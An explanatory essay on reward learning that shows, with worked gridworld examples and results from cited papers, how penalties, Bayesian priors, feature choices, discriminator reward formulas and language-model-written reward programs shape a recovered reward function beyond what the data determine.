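# Prior knowledge in reward learning: telling whether a recovered objective comes from the data or from the prior

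## Why behaviour alone does not fix a reward function

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an objective from evidence of what an agent does or prefers. The evidence can be a recording of someone driving, the movements of an animal, or a person's choice between two chatbot answers. The output is a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or texts and represents the agent's objective. Engineers use reward functions to train machines on tasks whose objective is hard to write down. Scientists use them to study why animals and people act as they do.

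Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine can use a wrong reward if it only has to copy a demonstrator, as long as it copies well. The reward does need to be right when someone wants to learn the demonstrator's actual preferences from it.

Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so a method that returns just one of them has to get part of its answer from the prior. The prior is whatever favours some rewards before the data come in, such as a penalty in the fitting procedure, a probability distribution, a choice of features or a starting point. The problem is older than reward learning as a field. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), and economists took up similar questions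 about utility in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this history and credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed in this way.

### A robot in a corridor

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum

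r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A very small gridworld (a toy environment made of squares) shows most of what goes wrong. Four squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A robot starts in square 2 and can move left or right. If it moves left in square 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is. Moving from square 3 into square 4 earns 1, and every other move earns 0. Once in square 4, the robot stays there and earns nothing more. We call this the goal reward and set γ to 0.9.

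The best possible return from square 3 is 1. From square 2 it is 0.9, because the reward comes one step later, and from square 1 it is 0.81. These returns are the squares' values, written V(s). Q(s,a) is the return from making a particular move and acting optimally afterwards. In square 2, moving right has Q = 0.9 and moving left has Q = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A move's advantage is its Q minus the square's value, which is −0.171 for moving left from square 2. The optimal policy is to move right in every square.

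### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this calculation backwards. The observer knows the corridor, watches the robot, and looks for a reward function that would explain its moves. This requires an assumption about how rewards determine behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model.

The simplest behavioural model is that the agent always acts optimally. It is brittle, since a single stray step to the left would rule out the goal reward altogether. The common remedy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to treat departures from the best action as random mistakes. In the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, version the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

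P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β)

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent, and β is a temperature. The agent almost always takes the best action when β is near zero and picks nearly at random when β is high. With β = 0.1, the robot in square 2 moves right about 85% of the time. The maximum causal entropy model uses the same formula but computes Q for an agent that will keep acting noisily and earns a small bonus for randomness. Papers on identifiability usually call that agent's policy "soft-optimal". In both models the observer has to assume a value for β, because doubling the reward and β together doesn't change the robot's behaviour. This is the mildest case of a wider difficulty in telling apart what an agent wants and how well it plans.

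Demonstrations are expensive when the task is writing, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to compose a good one. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, and train a reward model on them: a network, usually built on a language model, that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x,y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

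P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 1 means that people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with two options and a temperature of 1, so both kinds of reward learning use the same model of choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, and the paper classes learning it from human preferences as a form of IRL.

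### What the behaviour leaves open

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised it for finite problems and named degeneracy as a key issue: the set is large, and some of its members are useless. The plainest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including whichever one the observer happened to record. Any other constant does the same, provided it applies in square 4 too. (Leave square 4 out and the constant stops being neutral. A cost of 1 for each step before arrival is itself a reason to hurry.)

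Allowing for noise rules out a constant reward in this case. Under the Boltzmann rule, a constant reward predicts that the robot chooses each action with equal probability in every square, which clearly doesn't match a robot that goes right 85% of the time. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) generalise this remedy by applying a strongly convex penalty, of which entropy is one example, to the learner's policy, so that constant rewards no longer explain whatever the expert does.

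Potential shaping survives the noise. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add to the reward of every move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any route, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) added at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state (with the potential of the final, absorbing square set to zero). Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the noisy model, the Q-values of all actions in a state also shift by the same amount, so the action probabilities do not change either. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced shaping of this kind in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and also proved a converse. Apart from the positive linear transformations familiar from utility theory, it is the only change to the reward that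 is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable. In the corridor, if Φ is the value of each square under the goal reward (0.81, 0.9, 1 and, for square 4, 0), the reward for entering square 4 becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other rightward moves also have a reward of 0. Moving left gives −0.19 from square 3 and −0.171 from square 2, and bumping the wall gives −0.081. The shaped reward penalises moving left instead of rewarding arrival in square 4, yet no recording of the robot in this corridor, however long, could distinguish it from the goal reward.

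Demonstrations also leave rewards uncertain in places the agent does not visit. Suppose the robot is perfectly optimal, so it goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and never enters square 1. Suppose also that every move ending in square 1 earns an unknown amount x. The best alternative to the goal is then to go left and bump the wall forever, for a return of x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. That beats 0.9 only when x exceeds 0.09. So the demonstrations show that x is at most 0.09, but they fit −1 and −1,000,000 equally well. A noisy robot would sometimes stray into square 1 and reveal something about x, though ten short recordings might include only a visit or two. If square 1 were behind a locked door, even unlimited recordings would include no visits.

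How much remains open once all this is added up? Cao and colleagues give an exact answer for soft-optimal agents in finite environments, assuming the observer knows the transition rule, the discount factor, the temperature and the full policy π. For any function v on the states, the reward

r(s,a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, with v as its value function; T is the transition probability and the sum runs over next states. Since v is arbitrary, the observer learns nothing about it. A count of unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk reward numbers to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) facts. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. In squares 1 to 3 of the corridor there are six rewards, three observable probabilities and three free numbers.

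Setting v to zero gives a member of the family in which the reward for each move is β times the log-probability with which the agent makes it. This agent gains nothing by looking ahead, and steps right because that move has a higher immediate reward. Its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that steps right to reach a distant goal. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly assume the agent is short-sighted in this way.

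Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions and treat unvisited places exactly. For a fixed starting distribution and transition rule, the soft-optimal agents for two rewards r and r + h produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if h is the sum of a potential-shaping term and a term that is zero wherever the agent goes with positive probability. Since a soft-optimal agent gives every available action some chance, its behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes in places it cannot reach. The ambiguity is wider for an exactly optimal agent, because its behaviour shows only which action is best, not by how much.

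This result also makes precise the idea of a flat direction, a change to the reward that leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the weights to be learned. Each direction in the weights then represents a change in reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature of the fitting loss along a direction is proportional to the squared advantage of that change, averaged over the states and actions the agent visits. If the change never makes one visited move better than another, the curvature is zero and the direction is flat. If the change matters only in rarely visited states, the curvature is close to zero, which is nearly as bad in a small dataset. The flat directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher who knows the environment and the features can work out which parts of the reward the demonstrations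 will leave undetermined before collecting any.

Preference comparisons do not fully determine a reward model's scores. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels. If a reward model scored every answer to a medical question five points higher, it would fit the comparisons equally well.

More varied evidence can reduce the ambiguity. For example, observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, but most datasets come from one environment.

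### Picking one reward

Every IRL method has to return something, so it contains a rule for choosing among the rewards in the feasible set. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists heuristics, prior domain knowledge and extra optimisation constraints as some of the ways to choose. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As Parr (2024) presents it in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, their method also subtracts a penalty of λ times the size of the reward, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

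Some of these rules are mostly conventions. *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (2018) treats one weight of the cost as known, because the agent's path determines the cost only up to a positive multiple. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) adds a linear normalisation constraint to exclude trivial solutions. Choosing a scale is much like choosing between metres and feet, but choosing a potential, or a reward for an unvisited room, amounts to a claim about what the agent is after, which can be false.

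The most common device is a regulariser, a term added to the fitting objective that favours some rewards whatever the data are. The program minimises

L(r) + λΩ(r),

where L measures how badly the reward r fits the data, Ω is the regulariser, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much it counts. This looks like an engineering convenience, but it has an exact reading in terms of belief. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a reward after seeing data D proportional to p(D | r) p(r), the likelihood times the prior. Take logarithms and reverse the sign:

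−log p(r | D) = −log p(D | r) − log p(r) + constant.

If L is the negative log-likelihood, as it is for Bradley–Terry training and maximum-likelihood IRL, then minimising L + λΩ finds the most probable reward given the data and the prior p(r) ∝ exp(−λΩ(r)). For the squared penalty Ω(r) = ‖r − r₀‖², which pulls the estimate towards a reference reward r₀, the prior is a Gaussian centred on r₀ with variance 1/(2λ) in each component. A λ of 0.5 therefore gives each component a prior standard deviation of 1 around its reference value, and a λ of 50 reduces it to 0.1. Penalising absolute differences instead of squared ones corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at r₀.

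Bayes' rule sums the loss over the n data points, but many programs average it. The prior equivalent to a given λ is then n times as strong as it would be with a summed loss. The equivalence also covers only the single most probable reward, whereas Bayesian IRL keeps the whole distribution and so gives some probability to every compatible reward that the prior allows. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments. It also needs a prior, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that this prior has to match what one expects of the true reward.

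Along a flat direction, L is constant, so the regulariser alone determines where the minimum lies. This is true however large the dataset is and however small λ is, as long as λ is not zero.

Suppose the noisy robot in the corridor follows the goal reward, and the observer has enough recordings to know every action probability exactly. The rewards that fit are the goal reward and all its shaped versions. Even a vanishingly small penalty can then determine which of these the observer recovers.

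| Move | Squared penalty, pull towards the goal reward | Absolute penalty, pull towards zero | Squared penalty, pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Left from 1 (wall) | 0 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Right from 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Left from 2 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Right from 3 (into 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Left from 3 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.11 |

The reward functions in all three columns fit the data perfectly. The absolute penalty produces negative rewards for moving left. The squared penalty towards zero produces negative rewards for nearly every step and almost no reward on arrival. Only the penalty that already had the goal reward as its reference recovers it.

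The recordings fixed three of the six numbers, and they would have ruled out a reward that sends the robot left. But a researcher who published the first column as a learned objective would be reporting, in part, an assumption. The column would look right to anyone who knew what the robot was for, and it would fit every held-out recording from the same corridor. A recovered reward can look right because the data determined it or because the rule for picking it already contained it, and you can't tell which from the reward itself.

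## The ways prior knowledge enters a learned reward

The penalties that selected between rewards in the corridor example were easy to spot, because anyone reading the objective could see the term λΩ(r) and check what it favoured. Much prior knowledge has no term of its own. It enters through the list of features, the formula that turns a classifier's output into a reward, or a language model that drafts the reward as code. This makes it much easier to mistakenly attribute its effects to the data.

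### Penalties in the objective

The squared and absolute penalties used in the corridor act directly on the numbers that define the reward, and λ sets their strength. The absolute penalty suits a belief that only a few things matter to the agent.

Penalising the size of a reward's parameters works reasonably well when each parameter is the weight of a feature that someone understands. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained neural networks with 3,000 to 16,000 parameters to represent the cost behind a robot arm's movements, using a few dozen demonstrations per task. They found that penalising parameter size was often not enough, because parameters in such a network can differ drastically in their effect on the cost. They penalised the shape of the cost along a trajectory instead.

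Write c(t) for the cost of the state at time t. Their first penalty is

g_lcr = Σ [ (c(t+1) − c(t)) − (c(t) − c(t−1)) ]²

where "lcr" stands for local constant rate. The bracket is the change in slope from one step to the next, so the penalty is zero when the cost rises or falls at a steady rate. It applies both to demonstrations and to trajectories that the robot generates during training. The second penalty applies only to demonstrations:

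g_mono = Σ [ max(0, c(t) − c(t−1) − 1) ]²

The idea here is that someone reaching for a target makes steady progress, so the cost should fall throughout. (As printed, the formula penalises only rises of more than 1, which is looser than the strict decrease that the text describes. A plus sign before the 1 would demand a fall of at least 1 at every step.)

Both penalties encode assumptions about the task. For example, g_lcr is 1 for a cost that runs 0, 0, 0, −1 along a demonstration, where all the benefit comes on arrival, and 0 for a cost that falls steadily, as in 3, 2, 1, 0. Two such costs can differ by little more than potential shaping, which the demonstrations cannot detect. In that case, the penalty makes the learner select the steadily falling cost.

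Finn and colleagues removed each penalty in turn on two simulated tasks, reaching and inserting a peg into a hole. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm failed to insert the peg. The monotonic penalty improved results in three of four settings. They measured distance from the target, so the test shows that the penalties improved the robot's performance, but not whether they helped recover the right cost. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost that depended on the arm's position relative to the goal, so the assumption of steady progress already suited these tasks. The paper doesn't give the penalties' weights, so readers can't work out how strong a prior they impose.

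### Two regularisers with one name

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave the penalty general. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitating several agents at once, prints their objective in full. It looks for the cost c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of { E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) } − E_πᴱ[c(s,a)]

Here πᴱ is the expert's policy, and E_π[c] is the expected cost of following policy π. Under a good c, the expert does well compared with the best alternative. The objective has two regularisers. The first, ψ, can be any convex function of the cost and encodes beliefs about the reward. The second, H(π), is the policy's causal entropy, which measures how random its actions are.

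The entropy term is part of the behavioural model. It makes the modelled agent noisily rational, so it helps determine which rewards fit the data. Without ψ, the same rewards would fit, but the method would have no rule for choosing among them. Entropy can't provide that rule, because the goal reward and its shaped versions produce the same noisy policy and therefore the same entropy.

Experiments are easy to misread because the entropy term and the prior on the reward are both called regularisation. A researcher who removes "entropy regularisation" and finds that the results hold has tested the model of the expert, not the prior on the reward. The notation can add to the confusion, because λ multiplies the entropy H(π), not the reward regulariser ψ, in the version of the objective that Ho and Ermon's practical algorithm solves.

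The choice of ψ also determines how the learned policy imitates the expert. Ho and Ermon show that without ψ, a policy trained on the recovered cost visits every state and action exactly as often as the expert does. With ψ, the match is approximate, and ψ determines which discrepancies count. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that one choice of ψ gives the older apprenticeship-learning algorithms, which only consider costs built from a short list of features. Because ψ may be infinite, it can restrict the cost to such a family by assigning a penalty of zero inside the family and infinity outside it.

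### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian method expresses its prior as a probability distribution, which makes the belief explicit and usually easier to dispute. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several priors on the reward R(s) of each state. The first four in the table treat the rewards of different states as independent.

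| Prior | Probability proportional to | Belief about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a constant, for rewards between −R_max and R_max | Nothing beyond the bounds |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have rewards near zero |
| Laplace | exp(−∣r∣/2σ) | Most rewards are negligible, a few may be large |
| Beta | 1/√((r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max)) | Rewards cluster at the low and high ends, as in a task with a few goals |
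| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − h Σ R(s)) | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

A smaller σ makes the Gaussian and Laplace priors stronger. The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and J sets how strongly they influence each other. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy.

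Ramachandran and Amir offer a uniform prior for the case where the researcher is "completely agnostic", but it isn't neutral, because its bounds affect the recovered reward. In the corridor example, the perfectly optimal robot's demonstrations showed only that x, the reward for each move ending in square 1, is at most 0.09. Suppose the observer knows the rest of the reward. A uniform prior from −1 to 1 then becomes a uniform distribution from −1 to 0.09, with a mean of about −0.46. With bounds of −10 and 10, the mean is about −4.96. The estimated penalty for square 1 is about ten times as large, although the robot behaved identically in both cases. Ramachandran and Amir also allow a uniform prior with no bounds, but in this example the mean would then be undefined.

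Ramachandran and Amir (2007) tested an informative prior on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key or the door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in a single fact. The Ising prior favours similar rewards for neighbouring states because one fact often makes no difference. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. They generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and the Ising prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

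This is good evidence that a well-matched prior helps, but weaker evidence about what the demonstrations contributed, because Ramachandran and Amir built both the games and the prior and report no run without demonstrations. Such a run would have been very easy to do. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, for instance, the prior-only estimate is a reward of zero everywhere, so its error is the size of the true reward.

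Researchers who state a prior as a distribution must still choose how wide to make it. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count regularisation among the benefits of a prior, and complain that it is unclear how to choose the coefficient for penalties on policies and value functions. The same difficulty applies to σ and J. If researchers try several values and keep the one whose reward looks most sensible, their beliefs enter the learned reward a second time.

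### Priors from other tasks and from instructions

Instead of writing a prior down, researchers can learn one from tasks they have already seen. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by learning a starting point. Their method looks for network parameters θ such that a few steps of gradient descent on a new task's demonstrations,

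φ = θ − α∇L(θ),

give a reward with parameters φ that also fits demonstrations held back from the same task. No penalty appears, but stopping after a few steps keeps φ close to θ. For a loss that is quadratic in the parameters, this is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ, with a width that depends on the step size α, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call the equivalence a coarse approximation. The number of gradient steps, which looks like a detail of the optimiser, is therefore part of what sets the strength of the prior.

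The experiments used simulated houses, where an agent had to either walk to a target or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The prior came from 1,004 training tasks, and each new task had five demonstrations. The table gives success rates on new tasks in familiar houses.

| Reward | Pick up and carry | Navigate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prior, before any demonstrations of the new task | 6.0% | 35.3% |
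| Learned prior, after adapting to five demonstrations | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| No learned prior, same five demonstrations | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| Pretraining on the average of the training tasks, then the five demonstrations | 37.3% | 83.7% |

The first row is close to a prior-only run, which few papers report. The prior alone rarely got an object to its destination, so most of the success here came from the demonstrations. Comparison with the third row puts the benefit of the learned prior at about ten percentage points on the harder task and three on the easier one. A low score in the first row does not mean the prior is weak. Xu and colleagues optimised θ to be easy to adapt, so it can contain a good deal of knowledge about which visual differences matter without favouring any particular goal. Experience of other tasks can also do harm. In the last row, ordinary pretraining on the same data left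 the agent worse off than starting from scratch.

An instruction is prior knowledge too. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Their algorithm infers what else Alice wants from the state of the room. She has been walking about in it and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she cares about it. The robot then acts on the sum

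θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec,

where θ_Alice contains the inferred weights on a list of features and θ_spec contains the weights in her instruction. Shah and colleagues tuned λ. In this scheme λ acts after the inference, so a reader can still see which part of the final reward came from where. In one test they set the instruction to zero, and the robot picked apples because it had seen two apples in a basket beside some trees. The instruction can't have supplied that answer.

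They also tried the more standard Bayesian approach, a Gaussian prior on θ_Alice centred on θ_spec. The two approaches performed similarly, with some evidence that the sum was slightly more robust. Shah and colleagues doubt that the Bayesian version is as principled as it looks. Centring the prior on θ_spec assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles the instruction. But she has already arranged the room as she likes it, and she gives instructions because she wants something to change, so her reward and the instruction should differ in predictable ways.

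The inference also uses a Gaussian prior, and one experiment shows its effect. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival gave no evidence about her preferences. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. In a list of learned weights, a zero caused by missing evidence looks the same as a finding that Alice doesn't mind broken vases. The result also depended on an assumption about where Alice had started. When the researchers replaced her known starting point with a uniform distribution over all states, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

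### Features and function classes

Shah and colleagues' algorithm could learn that Alice cares about vases only because "number of broken vases" was on its list of features. Any feature missing from the list has a weight of exactly zero, however much data the algorithm gets. The choice of features is the strongest kind of prior, and it has no coefficient to report.

The corridor shows how much the choice of features can determine the recovered reward. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on which square the robot enters, there are four unknown rewards instead of six, and the noisy robot's three action probabilities leave one free number instead of three. (The observer can still add any amount m to every move that ends in squares 1 to 3, as long as the move into square 4 gets an extra 10m, which is what m per step would be worth forever.) If the observer allows only one feature,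 arrival in square 4, its fitted weight is 1 and the method returns the goal reward exactly, with no penalty in the objective. Different behaviour would have given a different weight, such as zero for a robot that wandered at random. But no behaviour could have produced the shaped reward that penalises moving left, because no weight on this feature can express it.

The features used in practice often encode much of the objective already. Finn and colleagues list some from earlier work: an indicator of task success for a robot playing ball-in-a-cup, the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow in table tennis, and indicators for collisions and for driving on the grass in a highway simulation. Once a designer has included the grass indicator, only the sign and size of its weight have to be learned from the data.

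Guided cost learning aims to do without hand-designed features, and it goes a long way in that direction, though not all the way. In its dish-rack task, where a real robot learns to place a plate in a slot, the input to the cost network is the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target. The cost has the form

‖Ay + b‖² + w‖u‖²,

where y is the network's output, u is the torque on the motors and w is a fixed weight. A bowl-shaped cost with its lowest point near the target is among the simplest things this formula can express. The demonstrations still have to determine how the gripper should approach, but they don't have to reveal that the slot is the place to go.

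In the pouring task, the robot had to find the target cup from camera images. Its success rate was 84.7% with the neural network cost and 0% with a simpler cost, quadratic in the raw inputs, because the simpler family was too narrow to include a suitable cost. Finn and colleagues also tried learning a cost directly from image pixels, but that family was so wide that the demonstrations could not determine which cost was right.

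### An always-positive reward

Adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon started, trains a classifier called a discriminator to output D(s,a), the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner earns a reward for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. The designer must choose a formula that turns D into a reward, and this choice can introduce prior knowledge even though all the usual formulas increase with D.

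The rewards −log(1 − D) and log D differ in sign. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so an agent gets some reward for every step, however badly it imitates. If finishing the task ends the episode and later rewards are zero, the agent has a reason not to finish. Because log D is never positive, it gives the agent a reason to finish as soon as possible, by any means.

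The corridor shows this effect clearly when the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every step then gets the same reward. The robot starts in square 2, as before.

| Formula | Reward per step | Return from going straight to square 4 | Return from never arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 1.32 | 6.93 |
| log D | −0.69 | −1.32 | −6.93 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

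The robot stays out of square 4 forever with the first formula and goes straight there with the second. The second behavior matches the expert's, although no expert has supplied any data. An experimenter who used log D in this corridor would see perfect imitation and could easily attribute it to the learned reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for each step it stays up. They gave the agent no demonstrations, fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5 and used −log(1 − D) as the reward. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's recorded actions directly. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

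Training the discriminator further doesn't necessarily help. In an example with three states, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while the learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The best possible discriminator gives the backward move a reward of zero. With γ at 0.99, the looping route still earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route, because the loop collects the reward for the first move twice.

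The third formula in the table, from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can be positive or negative. It is also biased early in training, when the discriminator easily tells a clumsy learner from an expert. Most rewards are then negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early to avoid more of them.

These methods have no equivalent of λ. The strength of the bias depends on the formula, the discount factor and whether the agent can control when the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, which other methods implicitly set to zero. If finishing and continuing both earn 0.69 per step forever, the robot in the corridor has no reason to prefer either until the discriminator learns from the expert. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

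Their discriminator also has a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply its output can change between similar inputs. They added it to keep training stable. Because the reward is a function of that output, the penalty also favours smooth rewards, which makes it another prior on the reward.

### Rewards written by a language model

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it can write a plausible reward function for many tasks without demonstrations. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one for inverse reinforcement learning. Given some expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, the model writes candidate rewards as Python programs. A fitness score measures how well each program separates expert states from the others. The model then revises the better programs using examples they misclassified, and the cycle repeats for up to 100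 generations.

The data can eliminate candidate reward programs but cannot add one that the model never writes. Once several programs separate the two sets of states perfectly, the fitness score no longer distinguishes them, and the choice among them depends on the model's prior. In the phone-control experiments, the prior also affects the evidence, because the model can decide which demonstrated states were unnecessary to the task, and the method treats those states as negative examples.

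On BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with instructions in English, GRACE learned a multi-task reward using eight expert demonstrations per task. An agent trained on that reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 demonstrations per task. Sapora and colleagues attribute GRACE's efficiency to the strong priors of language models.

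The strength of those priors probably varies a lot from task to task, judging by the generated programs. The reward for setting a timer on a phone reads the requested time from the instruction, and assumes one minute if it finds no number there. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for getting the leading digits right, and 100 for an exact match. About ten training demonstrations can hardly have determined all that, and a competent programmer could have written most of it from the instruction alone. The reward for Hopper takes unlabelled numbers as input and adds a bonus when the first two are negative, with a comment that they typically are in expert states. General knowledge about hopping would not suggest that rule, so it must have come from the data.

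Sapora and colleagues report no run that removes only the language model or only the demonstrations. They do vary the number of demonstrations, and performance rises from well above zero with one to a perfect score with eight, so the data clearly contribute. They also replace GPT-4o with a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and get similar scores on four simulated robots. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one particular model, but it reveals little about the prior, because two models trained on much the same text are likely to share it. The comparison with adversarial imitation changes the reward's representation, the search procedure and the prior all at once.

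The closest thing to a control is a set of three new BabyAI levels, which the researchers designed because the language model might have seen the public ones in training. On two of them, even an agent trained on the true reward almost never succeeded, so they are little help in judging GRACE's reward. On the third, where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, agents trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time and agents trained on GRACE's reward 35%. On most of the public levels, the two success rates were close. One level is weak evidence, and this one may be harder to express in code, but a drop is what one would expect if GRACE's results on the public levels were partly due to the language model's familiarity with them.

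## How the data and the prior share the estimate

When the prior is a squared penalty, readers can calculate its share of each component of the reward with a one-line formula. GRACE gives them no way to calculate how much of a reward program came from the language model.

### A weighted average

Suppose the reward for a delivery robot's route is a weighted sum of three features: whether the parcel arrives by noon, whether the route crosses a flowerbed, and whether it goes through a shed. A researcher shows someone pairs of routes and asks which route in each pair is better. In 86 pairs the routes differ only in punctuality, and the person picks the punctual one 76 times. In another 22 they differ only in whether they cross the flowerbed, and the person picks the one that avoids it 21 times. The two routes in a pair never differ in whether they go through the shed.

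Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the weights that best fit these choices are about 2 for punctuality and −3 for the flowerbed. Any weight for the shed fits equally well. The researcher had expected weights of 1, −1 and −1, and uses them as the reference reward.

Write θ for the three weights, θ̂ for their best-fitting values and θ₀ for the reference. Near its minimum a smooth loss is roughly a bowl, so

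L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², set the derivative of the total to zero, and the result is

H(θ − θ̂) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0.

(Halving the penalty keeps the algebra tidy. The matching prior now has variance 1/λ in each component instead of 1/(2λ).) H has perpendicular eigen-directions, along each of which it simply multiplies by a number h. Along any one of them the equation involves only ordinary numbers, and its solution is

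θ = wθ̂ + (1 − w)θ₀, with w = h/(h + λ).

The estimate is a weighted average of the best-fitting value and the reference value, where w is the data weight. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) uses the same ratio for curves fitted to noisy points and credits the framework to Gull and Skilling.

Each pair of routes varies a single feature, so the eigen-directions are the features. Their curvatures are about 9, 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the data weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the estimated punctuality weight is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

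| | Punctuality | Flowerbed | Shed | Sum of data weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 9 | 1 | 0 | |
| Best fit to the choices | 2 | −3 | any value | |
| Reference | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
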